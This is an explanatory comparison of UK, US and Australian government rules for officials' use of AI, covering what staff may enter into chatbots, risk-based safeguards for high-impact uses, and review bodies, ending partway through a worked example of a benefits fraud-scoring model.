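# Rules for government use of AI: the UK's CDDO guidance, US memo M-24-10 and Australia's DTA policy

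## The three sets of rules and what is in force now

Government departments use artificial intelligence (AI) for ordinary office work, such as drafting letters and summarising documents, and for decisions that only a state makes, such as who qualifies for a benefit. Between 2023 and 2024, the United Kingdom, the United States and Australia each issued rules on how their own officials should use AI. These rules affect the companies that build AI only indirectly, through what departments ask for when they buy it.

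The UK relied on guidance and a public register of algorithmic tools. The US sent its agencies a binding memorandum, M-24-10, with deadlines, and Australia wrote a short mandatory policy. The UK has since withdrawn its main 2024 guidance, a new US administration rescinded M-24-10 after about a year, and Australia is now on a second, longer version of its policy.

Two failures that did not involve chatbots show why governments wanted such rules. In August 2020, after the pandemic had forced ministers to cancel exams, a statistical model from the regulator Ofqual lowered about two in five of the A-level grades that teachers in England had proposed. Ministers dropped the model's results within days. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, averaged welfare recipients' yearly income across fortnights and treated mismatches with the income they had reported as debts. It billed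 hundreds of thousands of people for money that many did not owe.

### The bodies that write the rules

The UK's Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO) wrote the 2023 and 2024 guidance on generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images, audio, video or code on request. The office existed from April 2021 to January 2025, according to the UK Government's *Central Digital and Data Office* page. It was part of the Cabinet Office until the Labour government moved it to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in 2024, as Dunton reported in *DSIT blueprint unpacks vision for 'new' Government Digital Service* (2025). Ministers then merged it with several other teams, announcing the merger to Parliament on 21 January 2025 in *The State of Digital Government and Blueprint for Modern Digital Government* (2025). The merged body took the name of one of its parts, the Government Digital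 Service (GDS). Staff had considered many new names before settling on the one people already knew, according to the Government Digital Service's *Same name, new ambitions* (2025).

GDS leads the digital and data profession across government more by influence than by command, and its main AI text leaves much to each department. The last of the ten principles in the UK Government's *Artificial Intelligence Playbook* (2025) is that officials should use the principles alongside their own organisation's policies and follow those policies, especially on security and data handling.

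The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) has much more control over agencies. This White House office draws up the president's budget and oversees how agencies are managed, and its director can give agency heads binding instructions. Congress has also backed its role in AI with legislation. The AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to issue a memorandum on AI, and agencies must publish plans for complying with it every two years until 2036. The Advancing American AI Act, passed in 2022, is the source of the AI use case inventory, a list of AI uses that each covered agency publishes every year. Each agency has a named Chief AI Officer who deals with OMB and must notify it within 30 days of exempting any AI use from a required safeguard.

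Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) falls somewhere between the two. It has belonged to the Finance portfolio since 2022, when the new Albanese government moved it there only a year after its previous move (iTnews, *DTA to move from PM&C to Finance*). The DTA's *Entity resources and planned performance* (2026) shows a small agency, with a budgeted average staff of 273 in 2026–27, down from 328 the year before, and a mission to provide leadership, investment advice and oversight. But the AI policy gives it more power over other agencies than an adviser would normally have. Agencies must share their internal registers of AI uses with the DTA every six months and report high-risk uses to it, according to the APS Academy's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government*, a summary for public servants. The DTA can also bring a use under the policy by designating it as an elevated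 risk, a power set out in the criteria accompanying the agency's *Appendix A*.

### Timeline

| Date | Country | Event |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | US | Congress passes the AI in Government Act |
| November 2021 | UK | CDDO launches the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), a template for describing algorithmic tools to the public |
| December 2022 | US | Congress passes the Advancing American AI Act |
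| 29 June 2023 | UK | Guidance to civil servants on generative AI appears |
| 30 October 2023 | US | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, which directs OMB to write rules for agencies |
| 18 January 2024 | UK | CDDO publishes the Generative AI Framework for HMG (His Majesty's Government) |
| 28 March 2024 | US | OMB issues M-24-10 |
| 1 September 2024 | Australia | Policy v1.1 takes effect |
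| 20 January 2025 | US | President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 |
| 21 January 2025 | UK | Ministers announce that CDDO has become part of GDS |
| 10 February 2025 | UK | The AI Playbook supersedes the Framework |
| 3 April 2025 | US | OMB issues M-25-21, which rescinds M-24-10 |
| 15 December 2025 | Australia | Policy v2.0 takes effect |
| 3 April 2026 | US | M-25-21's deadline for safeguards on high-impact AI |
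| 15 June 2026 | Australia | The first new requirement of v2.0 begins |
| December 2026 | Australia | The remaining new requirements begin |

The Playbook is the UK's current general text. It extends the ten principles of the UK Government's *Generative AI Framework for HMG* (2024) from generative AI to all kinds of AI, and the Framework's page now carries a withdrawal notice. The UK Government's older and shorter *Guidance to civil servants on use of generative AI* (2023) appears to be still live, since its page showed no such notice on 13 June 2026. Its last update, in January 2024, added a link to the now-withdrawn Framework.

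British advice is still changing in smaller ways. Koopman's *AI minister updates guidance after 'don't thank ChatGPT' advice to civil servants* (2026) reports that the government published a page in late September 2026 urging civil servants to use AI sparingly, and that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had it rewritten within about a week. He also said officials were reviewing similar pages. Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reports that Ollie Ilott has been appointed to head an AI Taskforce in a new Office for Prime Minister and Cabinet.

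In the US, President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* explained that this did not undo what agencies had already done under the order. M-24-10 therefore stayed in force for ten more weeks, until Russell Vought, the new OMB director, replaced it with M-25-21 (Vought, 2025, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*). The new memo's tone is much more enthusiastic about adoption, though Brookings judged the guidance itself similar to what came before.

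M-25-21 is still in force. OMB's list of memoranda up to 24 June 2026 includes none whose title marks it as a replacement. OMB's later memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), applies alongside it. The later memorandum covers contracts for large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and expires after two years unless the director decides otherwise. Other agencies also publish interpretations of the rules, which can matter as much as new rules. In August 2026, the government's human resources office advised that AI used to support the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the category that requires closer risk management, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026).

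Australia's v2.0 is in force, but agencies were given a year to meet its requirements. The Digital Transformation Agency (2026) set 15 June 2026 as the start of the first new requirement and December 2026 for the rest, so it is too early to judge how well agencies comply with the whole policy. No v3 has appeared. The APS Academy's summary still described v2.0 in July 2026, and the APS AI Tracker's *Australian Digital Health Agency* page, which tracks that agency's public statement on AI, still compared the statement with v2.0 in October.

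### Whom the rules cover, and what counts as AI

| | UK: AI Playbook | US: M-25-21 | Australia: policy v2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Government departments and public sector organisations | Executive branch agencies, including independent regulators | Non-corporate Commonwealth entities; encourages corporate ones to apply it |
| Leaves out | No carve-out in its ten principles | National security systems; intelligence agencies are free of the minimum practices; the Defense Department need not list individual uses | The defence portfolio and the national intelligence community |
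| Definition of AI | OECD | Section 238(g) of the 2019 defence authorisation act | OECD |
| Advises or commands | Advises, apart from the ATRS duty | Commands, with some recommendations | Commands, with some recommendations |

Non-corporate Commonwealth entities, which include the departments and most agencies, are legally part of the Australian government. Corporate entities, such as the science agency CSIRO, have their own legal personality. The distinction in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Implementation* (2025) page comes from the Public Governance, Performance and Accountability Act 2013.

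The American and Australian texts differ most on defence. Australia exempts the whole defence portfolio and the intelligence agencies, though they may adopt parts of the policy voluntarily. It exempts the Australian Federal Police and the Department of Home Affairs only for their intelligence functions. The US exemption depends more on the system than on the department. Neither memorandum covers AI that forms part of a national security system, which is roughly a computer system that serves intelligence, military command or weapons, or that holds classified information. Both cover other AI in the Defense Department.

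Many defence and national security uses of AI fall outside the American and Australian texts and have their own rules. The US Defense Department counted 378 AI use cases in February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report from GAO, Congress's audit office. GAO also found that the office in charge of the department's "Responsible AI" approach had problems with collaboration and staffing. National security agencies are under pressure to move faster, as DiMolfetta showed in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). The American and Australian texts therefore offer the least guidance on the uses of AI with perhaps the most serious consequences.

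The US memoranda also exclude some civilian work, including basic research and the testing of a product because its maker is the target of an investigation. A footnote in M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), explains that the second exclusion covers an agency that examines an AI tool to see whether the tool breaks the law, but not one that uses the same tool to investigate somebody else. Australia allows early experiments, provided that they do not commit the agency to anything, put anyone at risk of harm or create new privacy or security risks.

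The UK and Australia both use the definition of AI from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which centres on a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The American definition is older and looser. It lists five overlapping descriptions, including systems that can learn from experience and improve with data, and any set of techniques "designed to approximate a cognitive task". OMB added notes to both memoranda on how to interpret the definition. Under these notes, a system can count as AI however simple it is and even if a human checks its output, but software "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules" is excluded.

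Because of that exclusion, the US memoranda would not cover a scheme like Robodebt, whose averaging was arithmetic that people had specified in full. The OECD definition would probably not cover it either, since little in the scheme could be called inference. Ofqual's model is harder to classify. The UK's ATRS is broader, because departments within its scope must describe any algorithmic tool they use in making decisions, whether or not anyone would call it AI.

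### Advice, command and law

A statute is a law that a legislature passes. Courts apply it, including against the government, and it lasts until the legislature changes it. A mandatory administrative policy is an order from the executive to its own staff. It binds them as an employer's instructions bind employees. Reporting duties and pressure from superiors back it, and whoever issued it can withdraw it. Guidance is advice that an official may depart from with a good reason.

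The American record shows why a basis in statute matters. M-24-10 was an administrative policy, so OMB could rescind it without a vote in Congress, and did so after a year and six days. But the duties to publish inventories and compliance plans carried over into M-25-21, and Vought cited the two statutes as their basis. The British guidance has no comparable basis, as shown by the page that Narayan had rewritten in a week.

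A document's wording is a poor guide to how binding it is. The Playbook repeatedly says that officials "must" do something, yet the UK Government calls it guidance throughout. Some of those sentences restate duties from elsewhere, such as data protection law. The instruction to use the ATRS, however, is a requirement for central departments and some of the public bodies attached to them. M-25-21 is binding, but some of its paragraphs only encourage action.

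None of these texts gives members of the public a right to sue on it. A footnote to both OMB memoranda states that the text binds only agencies and "does not create rights or obligations for the public". If an agency refused someone a benefit with the help of an untested AI system, that person could not win a case merely by showing that the agency had skipped the tests. In the same footnote, OMB says it wants the rest of the memorandum to stand if a court blocks part of it, so its lawyers evidently expected some litigation. The British guidance and the Australian policy are not legislation either, and they create no claim of their own. But English courts generally expect a public body to follow its published policy unless it has good reason not to, so a department's own AI rules may carry some weight when a judge reviews a decision.

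People affected by a government decision must therefore seek a remedy under older, more general law on discrimination, privacy, social security or fair procedure. Robodebt collapsed after a challenge under such law. When Deanna Amato contested her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the government conceded that averaged income could not establish the debt under social security law.

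## What officials may do with generative AI

In June 2023, British civil servants who wanted to try generative AI usually had to use a public chatbot such as ChatGPT or Google's Bard. The government could not control what happened to the text they entered, so CDDO's first rules mainly limited what staff could type in. Under the UK Government's 2023 guidance, staff must never enter personal data, classified or sensitive information, or anything that reveals government plans not yet made public.

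Officials can easily break the rule about intentions by accident. They may ask a chatbot how a country measures its greenhouse gas emissions, but not if the question would reveal an interest in a policy that is still private.

Staff must also check every fact in the answer against another source, even if it sounds confident, and consider what context it may lack. They should name the tool in a footnote, with its web address and the sources they gave it, even if they have lightly edited the text. The footnote rule suited occasional experiments, but few people are likely to keep following it now that ordinary office software includes generative AI.

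The CDDO guidance gives examples. Staff may summarise a published article for a briefing, and developers may generate code for a public website if their prompts reveal nothing about its security. Specialists may search large collections of text for patterns, though not normally with public tools. One team searched reports on maternity care. It used data that could not identify patients, ran the tool on a government server and asked clinicians to examine the anomalies the tool found.

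CDDO's guidance forbids, for example, using a chatbot to write a paper on a change of policy or to analyse a dataset without its owner's consent. CDDO objected because of the information officials would have to type in, not because of the quality of a chatbot's writing or calculations. This objection is much weaker when a department has a private tool that keeps its data secure.

### The ten principles, from Framework to Playbook

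A line at the top of the 2023 guidance now describes it as superseded by the Generative AI Framework, which CDDO wrote for people who build and buy AI tools as well as those who use them. The table shows who each of the Framework's ten principles mainly concerns and what the AI Playbook changed.

| Principle in the Framework | Falls mainly on | Change in the Playbook |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Know what generative AI is and what its limits are | Users | Covers all AI |
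| 2. Use it lawfully, ethically and responsibly | Users | Drops a sentence against using it to replace strategic decision making; adds research with the public |
| 3. Keep the tools secure | Builders | Adds the government's Secure by Design rules and the threat from attackers who use AI |
| 4. Keep meaningful human control | Users and builders | Narrows the decisions that a person must validate |
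| 5. Manage the full life cycle | Builders | Little |
| 6. Use the right tool for the job | Builders and buyers | Adds that AI is sometimes not the best solution |
| 7. Be open and collaborative | Builders | Describes the ATRS as a duty for central departments |
| 8. Work with commercial colleagues from the start | Buyers | Little |
| 9. Have the skills you need | Builders | Adds skills for senior decision makers |
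| 10. Follow your organisation's policies and have the right assurance | Users | Stresses security and data handling |

The UK Government's Framework makes people who draft an email or report with AI responsible for what it contains. Those who build a tool must test it before launch, monitor it for errors and bias, and limit the data it can reach. In one of the Framework's scenarios, an official asks an internal search tool how to apply for compassionate leave, and the answer reveals which colleagues are on leave and why. Buyers should settle early who will own any new software and who will be liable if it fails, and should avoid depending on one supplier.

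The change to the fourth principle matters most. The Framework called for a trained person to review a tool's output and for validation of all decisions that output had informed. The Playbook calls for human validation only of high-risk decisions.

The list of uses to avoid also shrank, from six to two. The Playbook still warns against fully automating significant decisions and against using AI on its own in high-risk areas. It no longer lists tasks that need very fast responses, high accuracy or an explanation of every step, or tasks for which data is scarce. Better models may justify some of these cuts. Removing the item on explanation is harder to defend, because the Playbook warns of legal risk when a department cannot tell how a tool reached its output.

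The UK Government became stricter about what officials may enter into AI tools. The Playbook bars all official information from public AI tools unless the government has published it or cleared it for publication. But it allows exceptions for products whose commercial licences set different data terms, such as Microsoft Copilot. These exceptions may come to matter more than the rule as more departments buy such licences.

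The Playbook also says that organisers of virtual meetings should announce a ban on third-party AI transcription tools, which can upload recordings without anyone noticing. A person must review any generative AI output before it leads to an irreversible action, such as sending an email. Taken literally, this rule would stop a department from letting an AI agent, a system that acts with little human involvement, answer correspondence without human review. Parts of the Playbook are out of date. Its first principle, for example, includes the claim that AI systems "currently lack reasoning", which does not describe well what they can do in 2026.

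The Government Digital Service planned an April 2026 revision of the Playbook's section on buying AI, according to its *Guidance for AI adoption*. The page that the AI minister had rewritten that autumn expanded on the Playbook's advice to choose sustainable options. According to Haslam's *UK government tells staff to stop thanking AI chatbots* (2026), the draft recommended lighter models and shorter prompts, and told staff that they did not need to thank a chatbot.

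### American agencies write their own rules

OMB left this kind of staff guidance to the agencies. M-24-10 set no common list of what employees could type into a chatbot. M-25-21 gave each agency 270 days, until 29 December 2025, to write its own policy on acceptable uses of generative AI and the safeguards for them. Under M-25-21, one agency can therefore permit a use that another prohibits.

Vought told agencies to set clear expectations for their workforce, particularly where AI supports consequential decisions. He also advised them to seek contracts that bar vendors from using government data to train commercial products without express permission. Such contracts address part of the problem that CDDO tried to solve by telling staff what information not to enter.

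Public information on how US agencies are preparing their staff is patchy. FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* found neither a compliance plan nor an AI strategy for nine of the roughly two dozen largest agencies, though both were due to be published by 30 September 2025. The Interior Department reported that the various meanings of "AI" had caused "skepticism and confusion", and promised training with examples from its own work. The Energy Department complained that staff could not get the latest tools because the tools were still awaiting security authorisation. Before the September deadline, the government's purchasing agency had already negotiated access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others for $1 or less for a year.

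OMB has been more specific about what agencies may buy. M-26-04, which OMB issued on 11 December 2025, sets two principles for large language models:

- **Truth-seeking:** a model must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty.
- **Ideological neutrality:** a model must not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". Its developer must not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

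Agencies must put these principles into new contracts. They should also add them to existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before a contract is extended. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures and give staff a way to report outputs that break the principles. The memorandum's two-year term ends on 11 December 2027.

A vendor must supply at least an acceptable use policy, user guides, a way to send feedback, and a summary of the model's training, risks and test scores. An agency may ask for more, such as the developer's standing instructions to the model or the results of tests for political bias. It should avoid demanding the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract.

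OMB defends the memorandum on the grounds that the government needs reliable answers, free from ideological bias. A hidden slant in either direction would be a serious problem in a system that thousands of officials consult. The main objection is that there is no agreed test of neutrality, so agencies under political leadership have to judge it. The title of the executive order behind the memorandum, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, gives little reason to expect even-handed judgments. A vendor might adjust its models to please the administration, which could also affect members of the public who use the same models. This worry is greater because OMB set no pass mark for neutrality. However, large developers already publish much of what the memorandum requires as a minimum, so its effect will depend on how agencies use their power to ask for more and to end contracts.

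### Australia relaxes its advice

Australia's guidance was stricter at first. According to Information Age's *Government warns on generative AI use*, the DTA's first interim guidance, in July 2023, limited public tools to low-risk situations and called using them for decisions or for writing application code an "unacceptable risk". The November version, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Interim guidance on government use of public generative AI tools* (2023), let staff generate code if a suitably skilled person reviewed it.

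Under that version's two "golden rules", officials had to be able to explain and take ownership of their advice and decisions, and had to assume that anything they typed into a public tool could become public. They could enter government information only if it was already public or someone with the authority to release it had judged it fit to be. In one example, an official drafting a tender may ask Google Bard about monitor resolutions but should not mention the tender, because the question and his government email address together could reveal that his agency was about to buy monitors. Agencies could set stricter rules. iTnews' *Government's "interim" generative AI guide emphasises low-risk use cases* reported that Home Affairs had blocked open access to ChatGPT and allowed experiments case by case.

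In October 2025, the Digital Transformation Agency (2025) replaced the interim guidance with separate pages for staff and for agencies. Staff may now enter information classified as OFFICIAL, the level for routine government business, if their agency agrees. Home Affairs, which had blocked ChatGPT, issued the security advice behind this change. Staff still may not enter personal information or anything classified OFFICIAL: Sensitive or above. Other people's copyright material is also still prohibited under the Australian Government's *Using public generative AI tools safely and responsibly*. Staff must still assume that whatever they enter could become public, which is hard to reconcile with letting them enter routine material that nobody has cleared for release.

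Each agency decides whether to allow public tools. The Australian Government's *Managing access to public generative AI tools* recommends allowing them by default where appropriate, with controls such as warning screens and software that blocks uploads. For more sensitive work, it recommends tools that have passed a security assessment. The Department of Finance is developing GovAI Chat, a general-purpose tool for the whole public service, according to a departmental statement reproduced by ANU Cybernetics.

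Australia also goes furthest on training. Version 2.0 of its policy requires agencies to train staff, which the previous version only recommended. The UK encourages civil servants to take free courses, some of which were developed with technology companies, according to the Government Digital Service's *Launching the Artificial Intelligence Playbook for the UK Government* (2025). M-25-21 requires the largest US agencies to plan for AI literacy among non-specialist staff, but lets the agencies decide the content.

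### One task under the three sets of rules

Suppose an official has several thousand responses to a public consultation, many with names and addresses, and wants a chatbot to summarise them.

| | Public chatbot, names included | Public chatbot, names removed | Department's own secure tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK guidance, 2023 | Forbidden | Forbidden if the text is sensitive or reveals the government's intentions | Gives a similar use as acceptable, without identifying details |
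| UK Playbook | Forbidden | Forbidden until published or cleared for publication | Possible after a data protection assessment, subject to departmental policy |
| US, M-25-21 | Agency decides | Agency decides | Agency decides |
| Australia, November 2023 | Forbidden | Only if fit for publication | Agency decides, with a security assessment in mind |
| Australia, current | Forbidden | Possible for OFFICIAL information if the agency agrees, but copyright may prevent it | Agency decides |

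In Britain, deleting the names does not solve the problem, because the responses are still unpublished official information and somebody who describes a rare illness or a dispute with a neighbour may be identifiable anyway. An official using a departmental tool must first make sure that a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the privacy risks, covers the task, and should remove any personal data the summary does not need. Street addresses can usually be removed, though the region may be worth keeping if ministers want to know how opinion varies across the country. Someone should then compare the summary with the original responses.

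An American official would have to check the agency's own policy, and privacy law would still apply. The problem may be smaller in the US, because agencies routinely publish comments on proposed rules, often with the commenters' names. M-26-04 does not settle what the official may enter into the chatbot, but it requires a reporting channel that the official could use if the chatbot gave one side's arguments an ideological slant.

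A strict reading of Australia's copyright rule would keep many submissions out of a public chatbot even with names removed, because people who write submissions normally own the copyright in them. According to the Australian Government's appendices, a summarising tool that an agency builds to handle personal data comes under the main AI policy. For a general product such as Copilot, the agency can assess either the whole product at its highest level of risk or each use separately.

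### Whether staff know and follow the rules

There is little direct evidence that officials know these rules, and less that they follow them. An Alan Turing Institute survey of almost a thousand British public sector professionals found that nearly half were aware of generative AI and more than a fifth already used it, according to *Demystifying generative AI for government*, a page from Amazon's cloud business. Only about a third thought their workplace had clear guidance. But the respondents worked in fields such as health, education and social care rather than in central government, and the survey came before the Framework.

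More recent British evidence is mostly about the support the government offers staff. In March 2026, the minister Baroness Lloyd of Effra was asked how the government ensured accuracy and data security when civil servants drafted with AI, and she pointed to guidance, training and an online AI Knowledge Hub. Ingham (2026) reported in *Whitehall's AI playbook* that the Department for Business and Trade offered specialist AI training alongside the launch of its internal tool, Ask DBT. Neither source shows how often staff paste information they should not share into AI tools.

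Outsiders cannot always see the rules in a particular department. Australia's Department of Finance released its March and April 2026 staff guidance under freedom of information law, according to Digital Watch's *Australian Finance Department releases internal AI guidance*. The DTA warns agencies that restrictive policies cause "significant shadow usage", meaning staff use AI tools outside their employer's oversight. The claim is plausible and is the DTA's best argument for allowing access, but its advice gives no figures to support it.

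## Deciding which uses need safeguards, and applying them

Rules about what staff may type into a chatbot do little to protect someone who loses a benefit because a model marked their claim as suspicious. To address such uses, the US and Australia require agencies to sort their AI uses by risk and take extra care with the riskier ones. The UK has no common sorting rule and relies instead on its ten principles, data protection law and each department's own checks.

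### The American test

Under M-24-10, a US agency's use of AI needs safeguards if the AI's output serves as a "principal basis" for a decision or action that significantly affects rights or safety. The memo calls a use rights-impacting if it affects a particular person's or organisation's civil rights, equal opportunities or access to critical services such as healthcare and public housing. It calls a use safety-impacting if it could endanger people, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets.

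Neither OMB memorandum defines "principal basis". If a model recommends refusing an application and an official agrees after reviewing the file for ten minutes, it is hard to say whether the principal basis for the refusal was the model's output or the official's review.

OMB tried to limit such arguments by listing purposes that it presumed to be risky. M-24-10 listed 14 purposes that affect safety, such as controlling dams, and 14 that affect rights, such as screening job applicants. The presumption covered any AI that would "control or significantly influence" the outcome, a test that is easier to meet than "principal basis". Vought replaced the two lists with one of 15 purposes and applied it only to AI that serves as a principal basis for a decision. Read literally, the new presumption is almost circular, because an agency must settle the hard question of whether the AI is a principal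 basis before it knows whether the list applies. The list omits election systems, emotion detection and child protection, though a use can be high-impact without being on it.

Under M-24-10, only the Chief AI Officer could rule that a listed use was not risky. The officer needed a written risk assessment of the specific system and had to tell OMB within 30 days. M-25-21 lets any "appropriate agency official" make the ruling and notify the Chief AI Officer in writing. The Chief AI Officer can reverse the ruling and must show it to OMB on request. Agencies must still publish a summary of each ruling with the reason for it.

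In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the US government's human resources office, issued hiring advice that shows how much depends on whether AI output counts as a principal basis for a decision. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports OPM's view that the output generally does not count if an official independently reviews the data and the logic before adopting the AI-assisted work, because the review then provides the justification for the decision. In *Hey Siri, hire a federal employee*, OPM complained that agencies had been "overly cautious" about the standard while an average hire took 87 days.

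Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that a tool can strongly influence an outcome without being subject to the safeguards. He is right to worry when the review is hurried, because OPM's reading assumes that the reviewer has time to form a separate view. Staff cuts make that less likely, and *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports the same view from an IT official at the Agriculture Department.

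### Fifteen safeguards, then seven

M-24-10 set nine minimum practices for both categories and six more for rights-impacting AI. M-25-21 has a single category, high-impact AI, and seven practices.

| M-24-10 practice | Applied to | In M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Both | Remains, with a cost analysis and a signature accepting the risk |
| Testing in real-world conditions | Both | Remains, as pre-deployment testing |
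| Independent evaluation | Both | Part of the impact assessment |
| Ongoing monitoring | Both | Remains |
| Human review of risks at least once a year, with new tests | Both | Periodic review, with no fixed interval |
| Action on new risks | Both | Part of monitoring |
| Training for operators | Both | Remains |
| Human oversight | Both | Remains |
| Plain-language public notice | Both | No longer a minimum practice |
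| Tests for disparities between groups | Rights | No equivalent test; agencies describe protected-class data and any planned mitigation |
| Consultation with affected communities | Rights | An option to submit feedback, where appropriate |
| Monitoring for discrimination | Rights | Part of general monitoring |
| Notice to people whom an AI-based decision harms | Rights | No equivalent |
| Human review and remedy | Rights | Remains, for all high-impact AI, "when appropriate" |
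| Opt-out in favour of a human | Rights | Only in pilots, when possible |

Under M-24-10, an agency had to finish the first three practices before it used a system. In the impact assessment, it stated what the AI was for, how it would measure the benefit, how the system might fail and whether the data suited the task. It then tested the AI in conditions close to actual use. If a vendor would not give the agency access to its model, the agency could send queries to the system and study the outputs. Someone who had not helped develop the system reviewed the results. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the risks, the agency was not supposed to use the AI.

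For the disparity test, agencies had to look for data about protected characteristics, such as race or age, and for other data that could stand in for them, such as postcodes. They then had to measure whether the model was less accurate for some groups and reduce any disparities that led to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias. If an agency could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination, it had to stop using the AI for decisions.

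Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to comply or switch the system off. OMB could extend the deadline for a particular use by up to a year, but could not renew the extension. A Chief AI Officer could also waive individual practices, but only if following them would increase the overall risk or create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations.

M-25-21 keeps the waivers and the duty to stop, but does not provide for extensions. It gave agencies 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to comply. It also exempts pilots that are limited in scale and duration and certified by the Chief AI Officer. In these pilots, agencies should let people choose whether to take part when possible, and apply the minimum practices where practicable. The memo sets no numerical limits on scale or duration, so an agency can use a pilot to run a risky system without safeguards for some time.

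The shorter list is defensible. Monitoring, yearly review and action on new risks overlapped in M-24-10, so merging them loses little. An opt-out requires an agency to keep a human service running in parallel, and M-24-10 already allowed waivers where this caused undue hardship. The required signature is an improvement because one identifiable person must accept the risk after seeing the independent reviewer's comments.

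The loss of the disparity test is more serious. Agencies must still obey discrimination law and monitor for civil rights violations, but an agency that never compares error rates between groups may not discover that it is breaking the law. M-25-21 also does not require agencies to tell people that AI contributed to a decision against them, so people can appeal the decision but will not know to question the model. Agencies normally write to people about adverse decisions anyway, so dropping this notice probably saved them little.

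### Australia's impact assessments

Australia casts a wider net. Under the criteria from the Digital Transformation Agency, a use case is in scope of policy v2.0 if any of these is true:

- Its use, misuse or failure could cause "more than insignificant harm".
- It will materially influence administrative decisions.
- The public may interact with it, or feel significant effects from it, without human review.
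- Its design involves personal, sensitive or security-classified information.
- The DTA has designated it as an elevated risk.

"Materially influence" is an easier test to meet than "principal basis", and using personal data is enough by itself. Agencies should also look carefully at uses in areas such as recruitment, policing, health and education, though these are not automatically high-risk.

Under the Digital Transformation Agency's (DTA's) *AI use case impact assessment*, an agency that is designing an AI system records whether the system meets the criteria. If it does, the agency begins an impact assessment with the DTA's tool, or with an internal process that produces the same or a higher risk rating. The agency must finish the assessment and apply the agreed controls before deploying the system. Afterwards it monitors the system and updates the assessment when the use changes materially.

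The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA)'s *Use case review and next steps* explains that each assessment produces two ratings. The inherent rating describes the risk before any controls, and the residual rating describes the risk that remains after them. If the inherent rating is medium, the policy advises the agency to consider oversight by a board or senior executive, but does not require it. If it is high, the policy requires such oversight, and the agency must report the use to its accountable official. A high rating does not by itself prevent deployment, but if the agency decides to deploy the system, it must also tell the DTA and review the use at least every 12 months.

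Agencies must begin these assessments by 15 December 2026 and deal with existing uses by 30 April 2027. Preparation was at an early stage at the start of the year. The Department of Social Services' January statement marked most of the policy's requirements as "In development", with due dates as late as December, according to the APS AI Tracker's *Department of Social Services*.

### The AI Review Committee

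The original plan included a stronger central check. In November 2025, the Digital Transformation Agency (2025) announced that agencies would send high-risk uses to a new AI Review Committee. The government announced the committee's establishment in June 2026, with a narrower remit than the 2025 announcement suggested. The committee gives non-binding advice on new uses whose residual rating is high, and on others that an agency considers highly sensitive, complex or novel (Digital Transformation Agency, 2026). It also examines serious incidents once the agency has finished its own response.

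Because referral depends on the residual rating, an agency can rate a system as high-risk, decide that its own controls reduce the risk to medium, and never consult the committee. Agencies' judgments about their own controls most need a second opinion. But a committee that meets every six weeks could not examine every use of personal data, and agencies might take less care if somebody else made the final decision. The Digital Transformation Agency's *About the AI Review Committee* stresses that agencies remain responsible for their own risks.

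The committee's six members all come from government and include the privacy commissioner and the head of the AI Safety Institute. The chief executive of the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) chairs it. The DTA planned one or two initial reviews for late 2026 and reviews of all high-risk cases by early 2027. A Department of Finance briefing put the funding at A$7.7 million over four years, which also has to cover the DTA's other governance work.

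### Britain relies on general law

British departments have no list of uses presumed to be risky and no official who must approve exceptions. The UK Government's Playbook covers governance boards, ethics committees and quality assurance, but each department decides how to use them. The nearest British equivalent to the American test is the scope rule for the ATRS, which the UK government says can cover a model that scores people to help determine their eligibility for benefits. However, the rule leads to a public record rather than safeguards.

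The UK's Government Digital Service (GDS) also has an advisory panel. *GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* (2025) calls for views from industry, academia and civil society, whereas Australia's committee has only government members.

More of the UK's safeguards come from legislation than from the CDDO guidance. A department must assess the privacy risks before it processes personal data in a way likely to endanger people's rights. If nobody is meaningfully involved in a significant decision, the person affected can generally ask for human intervention and contest the result. Public bodies must also consider how their policies affect groups such as ethnic minorities and disabled people. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this equality duty because the force had not done enough to check its facial recognition software for racial or sex bias.

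That ruling came close to requiring the disparity test that M-25-21 dropped, and a British court can enforce it. But litigation is slow, and people have to know about a system before they can challenge it, so a department can run a poorly tested model for years before a judge considers it.

### One fraud model under the three systems

Suppose a benefits agency uses a model to score 10,000 claims for fraud risk, and 100 of the claims are fraudulent. The model flags 80 of those, but it also flags 5% of the 9,900 honest claims, or 495. A caseworker reviews the 575 flagged claims and decides whether to stop payment. About 86% of the flagged claims are honest, so a caseworker who simply follows the score will harm many honest claimants by stopping their payments.

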